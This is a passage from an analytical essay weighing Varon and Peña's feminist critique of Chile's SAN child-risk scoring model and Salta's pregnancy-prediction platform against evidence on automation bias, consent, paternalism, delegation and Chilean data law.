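The public evidence on unequal treatment concerns only income. The developers found that the model was better at identifying at-risk children from poorer families than from richer ones, because poorer families had more contact with public services. They couldn't measure the gap well, because only half of the children under four had a socioeconomic classification. They thought the gap was less worrying than bias in a criminal justice tool, since a high score led only to an offer of help. The ministry refused to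 give Valderrama a breakdown of high-risk children by sex, income, migrant status or disability.

The case for SAN is that the harm has usually happened by the time a court removes a child, and that an office with few staff has to choose whom to visit first. Interest in prediction has outlasted Piñera's government. A 2026 policy paper from UDP, a university in Santiago, argues that research shows it is possible to detect which children are at greatest risk of being mistreated again. Those children are already known to the authorities, however, so the task differs from scoring children with no such history.

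Earlier detection also helps only if a service is available. Chile's children's ombudsman, the Defensoría de la Niñez, reports in *Balance inicial a la implementación de las Oficinas Locales de la Niñez* (2025) that 44.8% of protection measures were on a waiting list in 2023. These measures are for children who need specialised protection, and identifying families more accurately would not shorten the queue.

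### How caseworkers use risk scores

The government's assurance that humans decide would mean little if caseworkers simply followed the score, a tendency known as automation bias. No published study examines how Chilean staff use SAN. Most of the relevant evidence comes from the United States, particularly Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Vaithianathan's team built the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

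Since 2016, staff on the county's child protection hotline have used a score to help decide whether to investigate when someone reports a family. Virginia Eubanks criticised the tool in *Automating Inequality*, the book that Varon and Peña draw on for their idea of surveillance of the poor. She argued that it confused "parenting while poor" with poor parenting, because it relied on records of public services, which wealthier families can avoid by paying for private help. She also suspected that staff were adjusting their own judgement to match the score. The county published a rebuttal, stressing that the tool scores only families whom someone has already reported and doesn't decide whether to remove a child.

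Later studies partly support the county on automation bias. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a technical fault that had made the Allegheny tool display some wrong scores. Staff were more likely to override a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault, so they were evidently using other information as well. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), found that if the county had followed the tool alone, the shares of Black and white children investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9. This supports human discretion, but it also supports the concern that the score itself would treat groups unequally.

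The strongest evidence that a score can help children comes from *Better Together?*, a randomised trial in Colorado by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills. The trial randomised whether child protection teams saw a risk score when deciding which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Access to the score reduced hospital visits for child injuries by roughly 30%. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores, and their notes suggest that the tool let them concentrate on other details of the report.

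This result counts against the view that such scores can only serve surveillance. But in Colorado, as in Allegheny, somebody had already reported a concern, and staff could compare the score with that report. A Chilean coordinator may have only a name, a rank and some administrative data about a family that nobody has reported. The trial tested a better way to sort reports, so it offers little guidance on whether the state should approach families uninvited.

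New Zealand is a closer precedent for scoring whole populations. In 2012 Vaithianathan and her colleagues built a model for the country's Ministry of Social Development using 132 variables. Researchers later proposed to score newborns and follow them for two years to see whether the predictions came true. The minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study in 2015, objecting that the children were not "lab rats". She worried that officials would label babies as high-risk and then watch without helping them. The Chilean developers avoided this problem by using old records, in which the outcomes were already known.

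### The audit and SAN today

The ministry arranged for the Spanish firm Eticas Consulting to examine SAN for possible biases in its ranking, with money from the Inter-American Development Bank. In March 2021 Valderrama found no public information on the audit's criteria or results, and the government withheld the findings. It is unclear whether they have been published since. Officials defended their general secrecy by calling SAN a pilot. This is a poor reason, because outside criticism can most easily improve a system during its trial period.

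The pilot's legal position was also uncertain until Congress passed *Ley 21430* (2022), a law on the rights of children. It gives Local Childhood Offices the task of detecting risks early with a "targeting instrument". A decree regulating the instrument followed in February 2023, according to Defensoría de la Niñez.

The offices have since spread across most of the country. According to the Subsecretaría de la Niñez's *Informe Tercer Trimestre 2025* (2026), there were 276 in September 2025, and they had registered 75,826 children since January. The figures cover services and care plans but don't show how many children the offices found through a score.

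The government renewed the instrument's place in the system in a resolution of 4 March 2026, published in the Diario Oficial as *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información de Protección* (2026). Offices may normally process a child's data on their case platform only after the child has entered their care, but under the resolution officials may process it earlier for the targeting instrument. Screening children before any contact therefore has a firm legal basis. SAN does not appear by name in the resolution, however, so it isn't certain that the instrument is still the model the two universities built.

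Chile's new data protection law, number 21.719, dates from December 2024, and its rules were set to take effect on 1 December 2026. The March resolution refers only to the older law, 19.628, but the new law amends that one, so the reference extends to the amended rules. These apply to public bodies and cover profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour.

The scoring of children should therefore fall under the new rules, but families may gain only limited power to refuse it. A public body can process personal data without consent when it needs the data for its legal functions, and the 2022 law makes early detection one of those functions. The new law also gives people a right to object to automated decisions that significantly affect them, but the ministry could answer that a coordinator, not the software, decides whom to contact.

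That defence may be weaker under Chile's transparency guidelines. The Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación de Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) uses a definition that covers any computer system that supports an official's decision, if that decision leads to a formal administrative act. A ranking used to open a protection case could fit this definition even if a person makes every decision. But the guidelines are recommendations, and a first visit to a family may not count as a formal act.

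## What joins the two cases: surveillance, consent, paternalism and delegation

The Salta platform and SAN differ in purpose, technical quality and legal footing, but Varon and Peña treat both as examples of one way of governing poor people. They connect the cases through arguments about surveillance, consent, paternalism and delegation. A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others, and not all of them apply equally well to both cases.

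### Surveillance of the poor

Governments keep their fullest records on people who use public services. A model trained on those records can detect only recorded risks, so it will tend to flag a poor family before a rich one with the same problems. Officials then visit the family and add what they find to its file. Varon and Peña conclude that such systems increase state surveillance of poor people, whatever officials intend.

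Salta fits this account well, because the agents mainly surveyed low-income districts. Chile fits less clearly, because Valderrama reports that the Social Registry of Households covers nearly 75% of the population, so SAN is not simply a list of the poor. But the variables include burglaries, unemployment, single-parent homes and drunken brawls near a child's home, and he expects high scores to cluster in poor neighbourhoods. More visits there could produce more alerts, which could lead to more visits. By 2021 the ministry had not added local professionals' alerts to the model's data, and this omission would have weakened any such loop. Nobody has measured whether the loop exists.

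Varon and Peña ask why no government has piloted a system that labels rich young politicians as "predestined" to corruption. This overstates the contrast with how governments treat the poor, since tax authorities do use risk models to choose whom to audit. But a tax audit follows from a duty the taxpayer already has, while SAN can send an official to a family that has broken no rule and asked for nothing.

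Defenders of prediction reply that nobody can help families without finding them first. The IDB (Inter-American Development Bank) makes this argument for a set of Colombian models with about 56 variables. The models are meant to direct child protection work towards high-risk groups and places, down to single blocks, because the state usually reacts only after violence. Of 39,986 protection cases in 2020, 35.1% involved sexual violence and 22.5% involved physical or psychological violence or neglect. Colombia's child welfare institute is still working on such models, and ICBF (2026) shows where in the country the cases with the highest estimated risk are.

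This is a good reason to look for people in need, but finding them doesn't always require a list of names. Argentina's Plan ENIA, for example, selected districts without scoring individual girls. Selecting districts is less useful against abuse, because a caseworker still wouldn't know which child on the block is in danger. The objection that a list of names isn't always needed therefore counts heavily against the Salta platform and less against SAN.

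### Consent and the SAN letters

Varon and Peña base their account of consent on feminist writing about sex and power. They rely particularly on the scholar Sara Ahmed, who describes being subordinate as being "deprived of no" and writes that "to be deprived of no is to be determined by another's will." They also cite the French philosopher Geneviève Fraisse, who distinguishes consent that a person chooses from consent that she endures.

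Varon and Peña argue that a person's agreement makes the use of their data acceptable only if they could have refused. People who would lose a benefit they depend on cannot really refuse, and governments often demand data in exchange for such benefits. A signature given in these conditions therefore doesn't justify what the government does with the data. Better privacy notices would not help, because the person lacks power as well as information.

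The clearest example is SISBÉN, the Colombian system that uses household surveys to decide who qualifies for social benefits. Citing López's *Experimentando con la pobreza* (2020), Varon and Peña report that people must let officials share their data with other databases or risk losing their benefits.

Varon and Peña call SAN a similar case. The guidelines for the Local Childhood Offices contain sample letters for families to accept or reject the service. According to Varon and Peña, low-income families must sign the acceptance letter to receive benefits "from the programme", without clear information about how officials will use their data. In the rejection letter, the family states that it has decided "in full knowledge of the potential benefits of this service". Varon and Peña see this wording as a deliberate attempt to discourage families from leaving.

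The words "from the programme" weaken the comparison with Colombia. A family that refuses loses the programme's own support, such as the care plan and family therapy. Neither Varon and Peña nor Valderrama reports that the family also loses its existing subsidies, and Valderrama describes the first contact as a voluntary invitation. Requiring people to accept a service before they receive it isn't coercion.

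The rejection letter is harder to judge. Hospitals ask patients who decline treatment to sign similar statements to show that they understood the choice. A mother might still worry that her signature would be used against her if her child later came to harm.

Varon and Peña have a stronger case about what happens before the letters go out. The ministry has already scored the children, so families can refuse the visit but not the score. The person being scored may also have no say. In Salta, heads of household consented for the girls, and in Chile an adult signs the form that permits the use of data. Someone has to decide for a toddler, but deciding for a 16-year-old is harder to defend.

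The 2022 children's rights law has also made the offices' work less voluntary. According to Chile's judiciary, the Poder Judicial de Chile, officials can report non-compliance to the Family Courts in an administrative protection procedure, but not in the lighter forms of help. A report can lead to a warning or enforcement. A family may still be free to turn down a first visit, but the visiting official now represents a system that can involve the courts.

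A more basic objection to the whole argument is that states usually don't rely on consent. Data protection laws generally let public bodies process personal data for tasks in the public interest, and few people think a tax office should need each taxpayer's permission. Varon and Peña acknowledge this legal basis but ask whose interest a system serves if it automates old inequalities. They argue that governments define the public interest without involving the people concerned, and that consent should become a collective, continuing process from which a community can withdraw.

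Their model is the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which forbids relocation without a people's "free, prior and informed consent". They concede in a footnote that critics object even to this standard, because it lets a people respond to a state's proposal but not shape the terms of the encounter.

The first part of the answer is circular, because an official who thinks SAN protects children will say that it serves the children's interest. The demand for participation isn't circular, but it is hard to apply. An Indigenous people may have recognised ways to make decisions together, but the families near the top of a risk list don't know one another and may not know that the list exists. Varon and Peña also don't explain whether a community's agreement would bind a family that objects. A public consultation before the ministry built the model would have been a more modest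 and workable requirement. The developers recommended only a second conversation with stakeholders, after the ministry had finished designing the pilot.

### Paternalism

In both cases, officials decided what counted as a risk and what families should do about it. Varon and Peña argue that if the people concerned had no part in either decision, the system imposes the officials' idea of a proper life on them. They cite a Chilean undersecretary who spoke of forecasting the first "symptoms" of dropping out of school, drug use and crime, which they see as describing poverty as a disease of individual families.

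Chile's own documents give the complaint some support. *Piloto Oficina Local de la Niñez*, an evaluation by DIPRES, the government's budget office, lists the situations that the pilot offices should prevent. Teenage pregnancy comes first, followed by problem drinking or drug use, delinquency, chronic psychiatric illness, child labour or sexual exploitation, abuse, abandonment and dropping out of school. The list combines crimes against children with illnesses and things that adolescents do themselves. A girl who is pregnant at 17 and a child whose father beats him don't obviously need the same kind of office, and the girl may not see her pregnancy as a problem.

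A later edition of DIPRES's *Piloto Oficina Local de la Niñez*, however, attributes risk to both the family and its surroundings, and calls for a new community component to help the programme address the problem more fully. It also records that staff had trouble identifying and contacting families in the first year.

Overriding parents is justified when there is evidence of serious danger, because a small child cannot define abuse or ask for help, and the parents may be causing the harm. This defence of paternalism is weaker for SAN, because the pilot offices excluded children with a known violation and approached families that nobody had necessarily accused of anything. It also gives no reason to leave out adolescents, or adults who went through child protection when they were young, when designing the system.

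Chile did ask families for their views after they had received the service. Case managers give them a satisfaction survey at the end of a care plan, and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2024) describes an evaluation of the 2020 pilot that drew on participants' own accounts. Such methods can reveal effects that planners did not expect, but they do not let families decide whether the state should score their children.

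Varon and Peña face a version of the same problem. Their case studies draw on official documents, press reports and other critics, but cite no interviews with the girls or families in the two systems. They also quote Ahmed's view that less precarious people may have an obligation to say no "on behalf of or alongside" those who cannot risk it. Speaking alongside poor families is easy to defend, but saying no on their behalf would be another decision made for them, and could deprive some of them of a visit they would have welcomed.

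### Delegation and data extractivism

Varon and Peña's last argument is that delegation may leave a family harmed by a mistake with nobody who accepts responsibility for it. A ministry hands part of its judgement to a model and the model's design to a company or university. Neither the software nor its designers are accountable to the families, and officials can blame an unpopular decision on mathematics.

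The work on SAN was spread across several organisations. Two universities designed the model. According to Valderrama, the private Chilean firm Actis then apparently built it into the ministry's systems, and another firm, MMAsesorias, took over maintenance in September 2020. Valderrama found no procedure for repairing the harm to a wrongly flagged family, beyond the family's right to refuse and the manager's power to close the case. When he asked how many children's scores had risen or fallen in the previous six months, the ministry said it had not calculated this.

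A defender could answer that caseworkers also make opaque and inconsistent judgements, and that a model can at least be inspected. But that requires someone to publish it, and the Chilean code remained private, although the developers trained ministry staff and advised that the state should own the code. The American studies also suggest that staff don't simply follow a score. But human review comes too late to change the most important choice, the developers' focus on predicting separation from the family. A coordinator can reorder the resulting list but can't change what the model predicts.

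The claim about data extractivism extends the argument to what the designers gain. Varon and Peña write that companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google use Latin America as a laboratory, and that every project feeds their databases and machine learning systems. They cite no source for the claim that every project does this, and in their study of Projeto Horus they raised it only as a question.

The best evidence that a firm gained from data comes from Colombia. Again citing López, Varon and Peña describe a SISBÉN contract that was part of a plan to build a national market for data analysis. The winning company would receive training from experts at MIT and a database large enough to experiment with. In Brazil, the agreement for Projeto Horus refers to the "experience and intelligence gained" in Salta, so Microsoft evidently took know-how from one government to the next while disclaiming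 liability for the result. Microsoft benefited commercially from this, but that doesn't show that it kept anyone's records.

In Chile the designers gained mostly ordinary payment. The universities' budget included a margin of 15.9 million pesos (about US$23,000), a tenth of the total. Their researchers worked with data without names on a protected computer and signed confidentiality agreements. Chile also wasn't the first place to test this kind of tool, since Vaithianathan's team already had one running in Pennsylvania. Varon and Peña point out that "social licence", the developers' phrase for public acceptance, became popular in industries such as mining, where companies need local consent. Borrowing the phrase is awkward for the developers, but it isn't evidence of extraction.

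### Do the cases tick the boxes?

In the Feminist Internet Research Network report, Varon and Peña conclude that the Salta platform and Projeto Horus tick all seven boxes of their oppressive AI framework. As far as they have investigated it, SAN ticks "most of the boxes", but they don't say in the text which ones it misses. The ratings in the table show how well their case studies support each tick.

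| Category | Salta platform and Horus | SAN |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of the poor | Strong: data on poor households and welfare registers | Fairly strong: fuller records on poorer families |
| Embedded racism | Weak: ethnicity was a variable, but no results by group | Partial: warnings from children's groups, but no results by group |
| Patriarchal by design | Strong: a pregnancy score for girls only | Very little |
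| Colonial extractivism | Partial: a foreign company's trial, but no proof that it kept data | Weak: mainly the "social licence" argument |
| Automation of neoliberal policies | Partial: Horus was meant to "optimize resources" | Partial: long argument on targeting, but no evidence of cuts |
| Precarious labour | None | None |
| Lack of transparency | Strong | Strong |

The conclusion that Salta meets every criterion therefore goes beyond the evidence. The report does not cover the pay or conditions of the agents who conducted Salta's survey, or of anyone who prepared the data. Valderrama's finding that SAN has more variables on mothers than on fathers is better evidence about gender in Chile than anything in Varon and Peña's case study.

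It must also be possible for a good system to pass a useful checklist. If a government used birth records to pay every family the same child benefit automatically, published its rules and checked for errors by ethnic group, its system would avoid most of the categories. It could still fail on extractivism and precarious labour, because its computers contain mined minerals and were assembled by factory workers. A means-tested benefit would do worse, since targeting poor people and collecting their data are part of its purpose. The framework can therefore distinguish between systems, but almost any computerised welfare programme for the poor will fall into several categories, so a high count is weak evidence that a programme is bad.

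The exemption for systems developed with their users needs clearer wording too. SAN's official users are caseworkers, so a tool a ministry designed with them could qualify even if no family had taken part. Varon and Peña clearly don't intend this, since they also ask whether the developers belong to the group the system targets. They call the categories a general guide for questions, and the framework works much better as a guide than as a score.

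### Reform or refusal

Valderrama studied the same Chilean system and reached a milder conclusion. He wants the ministry to publish what SAN predicts and the data and methods it uses, to let citizens challenge its results, and to let outsiders audit it. He thinks combining a prediction with human judgement and local alerts could be worth trying once the secrecy ends.

Varon and Peña think such reforms can distract from the questions Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum asked in an essay on AI bias: "Which systems really deserve to be built? Who decides?" According to Valderrama's own chronology, Piñera's team proposed the alert system before he took office, and the government created the Local Childhood Offices afterwards, partly to respond to the system's warnings. Because officials had chosen the system before they worked out the service, a later debate about consent forms or error rates was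 unlikely to end in a decision not to build it.

The question has a fairly clear answer for Salta, because the ministry never explained what a list of names would add to sex education and contraception for everyone. SAN is a harder case, because early contact might prevent some children's removal from their families. Varon and Peña cite a 2020 report by What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research centre, as evidence that prediction does not work well in this field. The Colorado trial suggests that it can, at least when someone has already reported a concern. Chileans would need the performance figures and evaluations that Valderrama asked for to decide whether SAN should exist, so transparency is necessary to answer Varon and Peña's question, even though it can also be used to avoid it.

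Their positive proposals are less developed than their criticism. They recommend the principles of the Design Justice Network, which put people whom designers usually marginalise at the centre of the process. With the scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, Coding Rights also created the Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies, a card game for imagining future tools. Its decks include value cards such as autonomy, consent, accountability and decoloniality, which came out of workshops with feminists from several regions. The game could help a group say what it wants before an engineer or official arrives with a product. The Feminist Internet Research Network report doesn't use the game to design a welfare service, so a Chilean official who agreed to abandon SAN would find little in the report about how to reach a child in danger.
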